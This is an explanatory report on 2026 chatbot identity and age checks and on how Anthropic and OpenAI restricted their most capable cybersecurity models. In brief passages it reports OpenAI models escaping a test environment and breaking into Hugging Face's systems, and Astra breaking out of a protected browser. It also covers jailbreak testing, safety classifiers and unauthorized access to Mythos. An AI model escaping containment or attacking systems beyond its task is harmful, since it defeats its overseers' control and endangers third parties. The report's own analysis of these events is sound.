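
Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* reported that some people took the policy to mean the internet was entering a dark new era. Anthropic replied that the requirement applied to a "small subset of users" whose accounts it had flagged for possible violations but not banned. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*, these users could appeal by verifying their identity instead of losing access. Anthropic also denied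 that the policy was connected to the US government's restrictions on its newest models, which Techzine had suggested as a possible motive.

Anthropic's statement is narrower than its policy, which allows checks "in certain circumstances" that it doesn't define. The statement may accurately describe current practice, but Anthropic could check many more people without changing the policy.

There is a good case for a better appeals process. From January to June 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one in ten appeals succeeded, but that rate can't be applied to all bans, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed and people with strong grounds were probably more likely to do so. Anthropic has not published how many users it asked for ID or how many kept their accounts as a result.

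### OpenAI guesses first

OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT from age 13, so it needs to sort users by age rather than exclude everyone under 18. In January 2026 it began using a model to predict which accounts belong to minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals the model uses, including the account's age, the times of day when the user is active and the user's stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a user talks about.

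Since August, OpenAI has placed users it believes to be under 18 in a version of ChatGPT with stronger safeguards (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). This version limits graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things. Parents can link their accounts to set quiet hours and receive some safety alerts.

An adult whom OpenAI wrongly takes for a teenager can stay in the version for teenagers without proving their age. To leave it, they take a live selfie, upload a government ID, or both, depending on the country. Persona, a contractor, deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on that account, so adults can keep it from analyzing their habits for signs of age, but only by giving Persona a selfie or ID.

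OpenAI published no error rates when it introduced age prediction or the teen version. The best available figure, from a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, is that the system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million minors who use it each week. OpenAI's advisers had opposed its plan to allow erotic chats for adults, and the company postponed the plan indefinitely in March, partly because of internal concerns and technical problems.

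The 12% figure does not include adults whom the system took for minors. When OpenAI is unsure, it chooses the teen version, which protects more teenagers but inconveniences more adults. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults who were stuck in teen mode and reluctant to hand over more data. Even a low error rate would affect many people. For example, if OpenAI hypothetically misjudged 2% of 500 million adults, 10 million of them would get the teen version.

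Teenagers may also avoid the system by logging out or giving a false age. Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how well the system detects teenagers. Detecting them correctly helps only if the teen version is safer. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It’s Time for Accountability* (2026), Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, called the teen version an "unacceptable risk" in October after finding that it did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional.

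ABC News' *Social media companies are trying harder to know which users are kids* (2026) reports that Meta's $18 billion settlement with US states includes regular outside audits and specific goals for how many minors it may mistake for adults. Figures on how many minors ChatGPT mistakes for adults would show parents how much they can rely on its age prediction.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

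Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, went further than OpenAI. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November and limit them to two hours a day until then. Minors could still create videos and stories on the service. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reported that the company was responding at least partly to questions from regulators. The company also faced several lawsuits over harm to young users, including at least one connected to a teenager's suicide.

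Character.AI first looks at account data, and adults it identifies correctly don't have to do anything else. An adult it mistakes for a minor can take a selfie, and Persona asks for an ID only if the selfie check fails. The checks started in the United States, and even there some adults never saw them, according to PiunikaWeb (2025).

| Service | Who has to provide proof | What they show | What the company has disclosed about deletion |
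| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude (identity check) | Flagged users, and others at Anthropic's discretion | Physical ID, often with a live selfie | Anthropic sets the limit; its help page gives no number of days |
| ChatGPT (age check) | Adults who want to leave the teen version, and users in some countries | Live selfie, government ID or both | Within 7 days |
| Character.AI (age check) | Adults whom the system takes for minors | Selfie first, then ID if that fails | IDs after one week |

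Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step". But she complained that the company had not explained how it would protect privacy, or considered how a sudden loss of access might affect teenagers who had become emotionally dependent on its characters. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks some teenagers have probably moved to less careful services, since companion chatbots that allow romantic or sexual role play are popular with them, but it doesn't estimate how many.

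Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). That explanation doesn't single out the age limits, so the bankruptcy is weak evidence that excluding minors ruins a chatbot company.

### What the law requires

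As of November 2026, no US federal law specifically required chatbot companies to test for or prevent harm to children. At the state level, Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counted nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. When a company knows a user is a minor, it must remind them to take breaks and must take steps to keep sexual images from them. The law does not require companies to check everyone's age.

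Some states instead require app stores to verify a user's age and pass it to the app's developer. Anthropic uses this information to block minors from Claude's mobile app, according to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. Adults don't have to show a document to every app, though they still have to prove their age to Apple or Google.

Since July 2025, Britain's Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks on services that allow pornography, and on some that allow material promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. Parliament wrote the 2023 act mainly for search engines and websites where users share material, so it may not cover a chatbot that only talks privately with a single user. It does cover chatbots that search the web, produce pornography or let users share their creations.

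Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required social media platforms to keep out children under 16. That law covers services where people interact with each other, so it does not apply to an ordinary chatbot. Separate industry codes, in force since March 2026, require providers of companion chatbots that can produce sexual or self-harm material to keep it from under-18s, including by checking users' ages.

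Italy is stricter with ChatGPT. Its data protection authority temporarily blocked the service in 2023, partly because OpenAI had no way to check users' ages. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* now gives Italy as an example of a country where users must verify their age to continue. OpenAI may ask users there for both a selfie and an ID.

### China's real-name rules

China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identity information before providing internet access, phone service, messaging or a place to publish. This applies to all users, not only those who seem suspicious. If a user refuses, the company must not provide the service.

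China extended this duty to AI through its Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis, which took effect in January 2023 and cover software that generates text, images or voices. Article 9 allows providers to verify users by mobile phone number, identity card number, business registration code or a national online identity service. A phone number is enough because people must already show ID to get one. Registering for a chatbot may feel no more intrusive than it does elsewhere, but the authorities can trace the account to a person.

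The voluntary national online identity service, which the government gave a formal legal basis in July 2025, gives people a code to use instead of their name and ID number. The code hides personal details from private companies but not from the state, so it might appeal to people who mainly fear a data breach at a private company. People who fear the government would not welcome it.

### The case against collecting IDs

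Critics worry about the contractors that hold facial data and dates of birth, which people cannot change after a leak. The Next Web reports that a security incident exposed about 2,500 files of Persona data on a US government-authorized system. The incident raises doubts about Persona's security, but nobody has fully detailed how sensitive the files were, so it does not show that anyone's passport leaked.

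A better-documented breach involved the chat service Discord, which disclosed in October 2025 that an attack on a customer-service contractor might have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. The contractor had used the photos to review appeals over users' ages. The case is relevant to Claude because Anthropic also lets staff review ID records for appeals. A promise to delete images soon after a successful check may not protect people whose cases remain open.

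Discord chose Persona for age checks in February 2026 but reversed its decision after users objected to giving their IDs to a company with ties to the investor Peter Thiel. His firm Founders Fund has invested in both Persona and Anthropic. Even excellent security would not resolve this objection, because it is about who holds the data.

ID checks also make it harder to use a chatbot anonymously. People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and political views, and some may stop if they have to attach their names. A company can store IDs separately from conversations, but if it can link both to the same account, a court order or a dishonest employee could expose who said what. Age estimation doesn't require a name, but OpenAI's version analyzes the user's behavior.

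Other people cannot pass the checks at all. The World Bank estimated in 2022 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Anthropic's rules also exclude people who have only a digital ID or a temporary paper one. The checks can also be hard for people with valid documents. In *Help with age verification*, a discussion on AppleVis, a forum for blind and low-vision Apple users, one person described struggling with Claude's age check. The person needed a second device to scan a code. They could see well enough to line up the camera, but someone who is completely blind might find that much harder.

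Ambrose opposes mandatory age verification for chatbots and prefers parental controls and safeguards against specific harms. Koh (2026) argues for compulsory checks in *Mandate age checks on AI chatbots to protect minors*. Ambrose's approach burdens adults less, but parental controls work only if parents set them up. Torney and Radesky note that such controls do little for most families on social media because people don't understand or adopt them.

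### Proving an age without giving a name

The companies mainly reply that they collect as little as possible. Persona's *Verifying Age* advises Persona's customers to start with an easy method such as a selfie and ask for ID only when necessary, though it acknowledges that no single technology is accurate for everyone. Discord receives only an age signal from its contractors. These practices limit what the chatbot or chat company learns about users, but the contractor still sees the face or document.

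A zero-knowledge proof could confirm a user's age while revealing less about them. A trusted body, such as a government office, checks a person's age once and puts a signed credential on their phone. The phone can then prove mathematically that it holds a valid credential for someone over 18, without revealing the person's name, birth date or a serial number that websites could compare. In July 2025 the European Commission published a prototype app that lets people prove they are over 18 without sharing anything else, and planned to add zero-knowledge proofs. An adult could still lend a phone to a child, and someone still has to check the original document.

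Suspicious accounts need a different solution, because the company wants to know whether a banned person has come back. In 2024 Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed "personhood credentials" for this. An issuer gives each person only one credential, which produces a different pseudonym for each website. A website can recognize someone it has banned without learning who they are, and two websites cannot link their records. But people could sell or rent their credentials, and the system depends on issuers not giving anyone a second one.

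Anthropic does not accept digital IDs for its identity check, but its age check can use Yoti, an app that stores a person's verified details for reuse. The AppleVis user got into Claude this way and planned to keep the Yoti account to avoid another difficult face scan.

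## Why were the strongest cybersecurity models withheld from the public in 2026?

By early 2026, AI models could find unknown flaws in widely used software and write code to attack them, which made them useful to both defenders and criminals. OpenAI and Anthropic responded by giving selected security specialists more access than the public. Anthropic at first withheld an entire model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release. OpenAI usually released a model to everyone and reserved a less restricted version for people it had vetted. By autumn, the two companies' access systems looked similar.

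### OpenAI's first program for defenders

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026 together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that could work on its own for hours or even days. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model the company treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for judging dangerous capabilities.

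OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as requests to steal passwords, and automated filters checked for suspicious activity. The company expected these safeguards to obstruct some legitimate security work. Users who verified their identity would run into the safeguards less often, and researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only program. Everyone in the program still had to follow OpenAI's ban on stealing data, making malware and testing other people's systems without permission.

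OpenAI expected many companies to release models with similar skills soon, some with open weights, and it wanted defenders to have good tools first. It set aside $10 million in API credits for teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

### Anthropic's reasons for a short list

Two months later Anthropic went much further. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it had no plans to make generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named the organizations that would use the model to defend their own software, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that maintain critical software brought the group to about 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

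Anthropic's main reason was what the model had done in testing. In a few weeks, the company had used it to find thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws the software's own developers don't know about. Some were in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic published three examples that the developers had already fixed:

- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it
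- a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem
- a series of flaws in Linux that the model combined to turn an ordinary user's access into full control of the machine

The Linux case is closest to what worried Anthropic's security researchers. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most concerned about the model's ability to turn flaws into working attack components (exploits) and join them into a complete attack. Attackers need a complete attack, which used to take rare expertise to build, while developers can fix a flaw without one.

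Anthropic also lacked safeguards that could reliably block such requests. It planned to try new safeguards first on a less capable Claude Opus model, much as OpenAI had studied the smaller versions of GPT-2 before releasing the larger ones.

Outside testing supported the claim that Mythos Preview was unusually capable, but its lead did not last long. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested it on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which no earlier model had completed. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. By the end of April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). A difference of one attempt is too small to rank the two models. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public about two weeks after Anthropic announced Glasswing, but with safeguards meant to block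 this kind of use.

### Unauthorized users from the first day

On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum, none of them on Anthropic's short list, had gained access to the model on the day of the announcement and used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and documents it had seen.

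A group of users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a contractor's environment. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating the report. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, the group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks.

David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". Anthropic had given access to only a few dozen organizations, but thousands of their employees probably had it. The Sora protesters had announced their leak, but the forum group kept quiet and reportedly still had access after two weeks.

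Lindner also concluded that China must already have breached the model, but that was a guess. The incident shows that a state could have exploited the weak controls around a contractor, although nobody produced evidence that one did.

### What the partners found

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reports that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity six weeks into the project. Most partners had found hundreds each. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the code had changed and Mozilla may have searched harder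 the second time.

Outsiders couldn't check the figure of 10,000 because the partners had not published most of the flaws. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, where independent security firms did nearly all of the reviewing.

| Open-source findings by 22 May 2026 | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Flaws reported by Mythos Preview, all severities | 23,019 |
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
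| High or critical ratings that reviewers had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked findings that were real flaws | 1,587 (90.6%) |
| Checked findings that were in fact high or critical | 1,094 (62.4%) |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Nine in ten is a very good rate for automated bug reports, and it makes the claim about the model's ability credible. The model was worse at judging severity, since more than a third of the findings it rated high or critical were less serious or not real. Anthropic did not explain how it chose which findings to review first, so the rates may not hold for the other 4,450. They also don't apply to the partners' 10,000 flaws, which were in different software and went through different checks.

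Maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic pointed out that many reports were recent and that it had probably missed some patches, but it acknowledged that patching was a bottleneck. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked Anthropic to slow down.

Companies fixed flaws much faster in code they controlled. Anthropic's business customers patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a security tool that ran on Claude Opus 4.7, a model anyone could use. By mid-April, OpenAI said its tool Codex Security had contributed to more than 3,000 fixes for high-severity or critical flaws. Much of the defensive work therefore didn't depend on a withheld model. The best argument for withholding Mythos Preview was that it gave defenders time to repair flaws that weaker models would have missed, but a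 shortage of people to write patches limited how many they could repair in that time.

### Chosen partners or open applications?

On 14 April, OpenAI opened Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber. It presented this next step as an alternative to Anthropic's list. The new model was a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer security requests and could examine finished programs for flaws without their source code.

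OpenAI wanted to grant access by "clear, objective criteria" such as identity verification, and did not think it appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Fouad Matin, one of its cybersecurity researchers, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in security, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

Anthropic had a good argument for starting with a few large organizations. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who will never use an AI model. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack on that partner could affect more than 100 million people. A company can also get to know 50 partners better than it could 5,000.

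But giving access to only a short list of organizations does not directly help a hospital or small company that has written its own software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) conceded that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, perhaps without safeguards.

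Open applications reach more of these defenders, but they give the company more users to monitor and more accounts that someone could steal or share.

OpenAI was more selective in practice than its principles suggested. It first gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security companies, organizations and researchers. In May, it limited the preview of the model's successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to defenders of critical infrastructure.

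OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) showed how responses differed by level of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declined to write code demonstrating a published security flaw and offered defensive help instead. For verified defenders, it wrote the code but would not run it against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber did both. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not expect it to be much more capable, so limiting access to it mostly restricted which requests the public could get fulfilled.

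On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations to its access list. They were in more than 15 countries and included providers of power, water and health care.

### One model under two names

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with strict safeguards. The Glasswing partners received the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity safeguards lifted.

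Separate AI systems, called classifiers, check requests to Fable 5. If a classifier detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is a poor measure of the effect on security researchers, because most Fable 5 users never ask about hacking. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged that some legitimate work would go to the weaker model and called the company "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

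On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. Only seven days later, it considered its own "robust enough". Anthropic may have decided to accept less precise safeguards. In the earlier post it wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, but Fable 5's were strong and blocked many harmless requests. Anthropic may also have been waiting for final test results.

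Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards, and didn't find one, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief early test. Anthropic thought it probably couldn't prevent every such jailbreak, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people before they used one widely. To help with this, it began keeping all prompts and answers from models of this class for 30 days, including those of business customers.

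Anthropic had to suspend both models on 12 June because of a US export directive. It later restored access and kept the two-name design. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says the versions available in November also share one underlying model.

### Why OpenAI delayed Astra

In July OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI software company. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Vetting users can't address this kind of danger, because no user had asked the models to attack Hugging Face.

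On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a new model that had played no part in the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that level, one above High, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

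OpenAI delayed the release of Astra and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that this might be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but withdrew that promise in February.

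By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra reached the Critical level. In tests led by experts, the model broke out of a protected web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. Astra far outperformed the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws.

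Under OpenAI's framework, Astra's Critical status meant that the company could release it only with stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were strong enough. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It complied with the rest, leaving the separate filters to catch them. OpenAI also added monitors that could stop the model if it seemed to be doing something unauthorized.

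OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the warning. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it went first to a limited set of organizations in Daybreak, OpenAI's program for cybersecurity defenders, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to get it within days. Notebookcheck reported that it reached Plus subscribers a day later, but only in ChatGPT's tools for longer jobs and programming. OpenAI had never announced an original release date, so outsiders can't tell how long the delay was. The company disclosed that it had stopped some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident.

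OpenAI released Astra to the public without its most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It gave those to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to more defenders through Daybreak. The company acknowledged that this would delay some legitimate defensive work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards might interrupt long tasks unrelated to security. In November, it introduced a version of Astra for vulnerability research, as Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reported.

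### How the two approaches converged

| 2026 | Who got the less restricted model | What the public got |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | Verified users of GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex with standard safeguards |
| 7 April | About 50 Glasswing partners (Claude Mythos Preview) | No Mythos model |
| 14 April | Vetted security companies, organizations and researchers (GPT-5.4-Cyber) | GPT-5.4 |
| May | Defenders of critical infrastructure (GPT-5.5-Cyber) | GPT-5.5 |
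| June | Glasswing partners (Claude Mythos 5) | Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model |
| August | Members of Daybreak's upper tier (GPT-5.6-Cyber) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| September | A small group of testers (Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities) | GPT-6 Astra with stricter safeguards |

Each company adopted part of the other's approach. In June, Anthropic began offering the public a restricted version of its strongest model, as OpenAI had done all along. On 6 October, Anthropic began moving the Glasswing partners into one tier of an expanded Cyber Verification Program, to which security teams can apply. OpenAI started giving its most permissive models to small, selected groups first.

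OpenAI's upper tier greatly expanded what a user could do. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported how often three versions of GPT-5.6 responded to requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5% of them. In the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, OpenAI removed the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still responded to only 2%, presumably because its trained refusals remained. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the upper tier, Daybreak Red, responded to 95%. A team simulating attacks on its own network therefore needed the upper tier, though Daybreak Blue could still have been useful for everyday defense, since the requests tested were unusually sensitive.

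### Are AI companies choosing winners in the security industry?

On the day Anthropic released Fable 5, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued that the two companies had become a new center of power. Security firms had long competed on talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also needed access to the best models. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Selective access also let the AI companies sell their most powerful models without releasing them to the public, at a time when both were considering a stock market listing.

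In August, OpenAI allowed companies including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to build its cybersecurity models into products and services for their own customers. All three had been among the first Glasswing partners. The arrangement benefits customers who could never get access themselves, but a small competitor without access can't offer the same product. This disadvantage is plausible but hasn't yet been measured. In June, Axios listed it as something to watch for. Evidence that a firm lost business because it lacked access would make the argument much stronger.

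OpenAI responds to this criticism by saying that objective criteria leave less room for favoritism. This argument is convincing for identity checks, but less so for the small groups OpenAI selects to test its most permissive models. Anthropic responded that its list was temporary, and suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually take over large security projects like Glasswing. Such a body could settle access disputes without a commercial stake in the result, but Anthropic was still running its own program in November.

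Other critics thought the warnings about the danger were partly a sales pitch. Sam Altman, chief executive of rival company OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Less than four months later, OpenAI delayed Astra over the same kind of danger.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, who had no such stake, called the project "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check.

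Schneier was right about the patches in open-source software and about the missing details. Anthropic had a reason for the secrecy, since publishing an unpatched flaw shows attackers where to look, and the industry usually waits 90 days before disclosing one. In April, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for many of the unpatched flaws. Once it releases the details, anyone can use the hashes to confirm that it had them in April, but not that the flaws were as serious as it claimed.

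Schneier gave no evidence for his claim about other models, and the British test contradicts it for early April, when no other model had completed the simulated attack. By the time he wrote in June, GPT-5.5 had nearly matched Mythos Preview on that test. The publicity was valuable to Anthropic, which planned to charge partners for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. Anthropic therefore had a reason to stress the model's power, but that motive doesn't account for the flaws that independent reviewers confirmed.

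## What must a security team prove to get fewer restrictions?

A security team that wants Anthropic or OpenAI to relax its models' safeguards has to prove who it is, explain what it will use the models for, and protect its account from intruders. If the team tests systems by attacking them, Anthropic also wants evidence of its skill or standing. Anthropic vets applicants through its Cyber Verification Program (CVP) and OpenAI through Daybreak. As of December 2026, Anthropic publishes a fairly exact list of acceptable documents, while OpenAI describes the kinds of information it may request and leaves itself more room for judgment.

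### What a higher tier changes

OpenAI's August test of advanced security requests, on which Daybreak Blue made almost no difference, also covered an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives all four results:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
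| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

To get from 2% to 95%, OpenAI had to train a separate model to refuse less. Security researchers had complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber, an earlier attempt, still refused too often.

The test measures only willingness to answer, so the 95% doesn't measure how much damage GPT-5.6-Cyber could do in the wrong hands, or how much damage the ordinary model's refusals prevent. OpenAI wrote the test, and didn't say in its announcement how many requests it used or how it chose them. Despite Blue's low score, Alex Goller of the security company Illumio thought Blue would have helped the staff at Hugging Face, who couldn't use the leading models while responding to the break-in there.

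OpenAI's own results for GPT-5.6-Cyber were mixed, although *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, the Infosecurity Magazine article that carried Goller's comments, reported that it beat OpenAI's other models at every task. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better at turning known flaws into working exploits on one test, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on a harder exploit test with a limit of 300 steps. Sol also scored higher at finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributed to the cyber model's shorter reports. Much of what a team gains from Red is therefore permission, and an impostor would gain it too, which is a good reason to ask for more evidence at that level.

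### The tiers in December 2026

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI requires vetting for ordinary secure programming, such as reviewing code or patching known flaws. The table compares their tiers for more sensitive work, as described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and OpenAI's Daybreak help page. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

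| Tier | Main uses | Who may apply | User limit | Target for a decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVP Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real | Individuals and organizations | None by default | Two days |
| CVP Red Team Access | Penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Organizations | 75 | Two weeks |
| CVP Specialized Access | Testing critical infrastructure, research on the most severe techniques | Organizations | 25 | None |
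| Daybreak Blue | Incident response, malware analysis, code review, checking patches | Individuals and organizations | None stated | None stated |
| Daybreak Red | Penetration testing, writing exploits, controlled vulnerability research | Organizations | None stated | None stated |

Anthropic introduced its three tiers on 6 October. Before that, the CVP had a single level that covered only Opus and Sonnet models. Every tier now also includes Mythos. Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. An organization waiting for approval for a higher tier can use a lower one if it qualifies.

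Specialized Access is for a very small group of teams, such as those that test flight systems, power grids or transfers between banks. To qualify, a team must show that it has authority to attack such systems and list the work that it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government. It moved the existing Glasswing partners into this tier without making them reapply for current models.

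The caps of 75 and 25 are stricter than they look. In Claude Console, where customers manage their API accounts, every administrator counts toward the limit, even one who never tests anything. A company with 70 testers and 10 administrators would exceed the cap of 75, and all its workspaces would lose access until it removed five people. A company can also add only people from the team named in its application.

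OpenAI's tiers differ in which models they cover. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or the models numbered 6.1 and 6.2. Blue members therefore have to choose between a newer model and a more permissive one, although OpenAI is working on extending the reduced refusals to Astra. Organizations in Red still need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic includes Mythos 5.2 even in its lower tier, Defense Access. OpenAI's test can't be used to compare how much Blue and Defense Access permit, because it didn't cover Claude.

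Anthropic bans some uses in every tier:

- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- damage in the physical world
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious intent

Some of these bans also affect honest testers. A bank's security team can't use Claude to flood the bank's own website with traffic, even to test whether the site would survive. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy puts more weight on permission. It forbids members from compromising a system without authorization or exceeding the authorization they have.

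### What the documents prove

Individuals who apply for Defense Access go through Anthropic's usual identity check, and organizations also go through its business check. Both describe their security work and accept the program's terms.

Red Team applicants need much more evidence. A company's own red team, the employees who imitate attackers, must document the company's security program with a security certificate, the cybersecurity section of an annual report, or a bug bounty program (which pays outsiders for finding flaws) that has run for at least a year. The team must also name its leader, confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, and show its skill with certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Government red teams need most of the same evidence but don't have to document a security program.

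A penetration-testing firm can qualify with a single credential in its own name. This might be accreditation from a body such as CREST, membership in an international forum of incident responders, or a recent credit in the public CVE catalogue for discovering a flaw. The CVE option seems the easiest to abuse, since a capable criminal could find and report a minor flaw in obscure software, though they would still have to register a business and show ID.

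Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with a third party, and warns that a LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. In 2020, a LinkedIn profile was one of the few things OpenAI asked for about the people applying to launch GPT-3 products.

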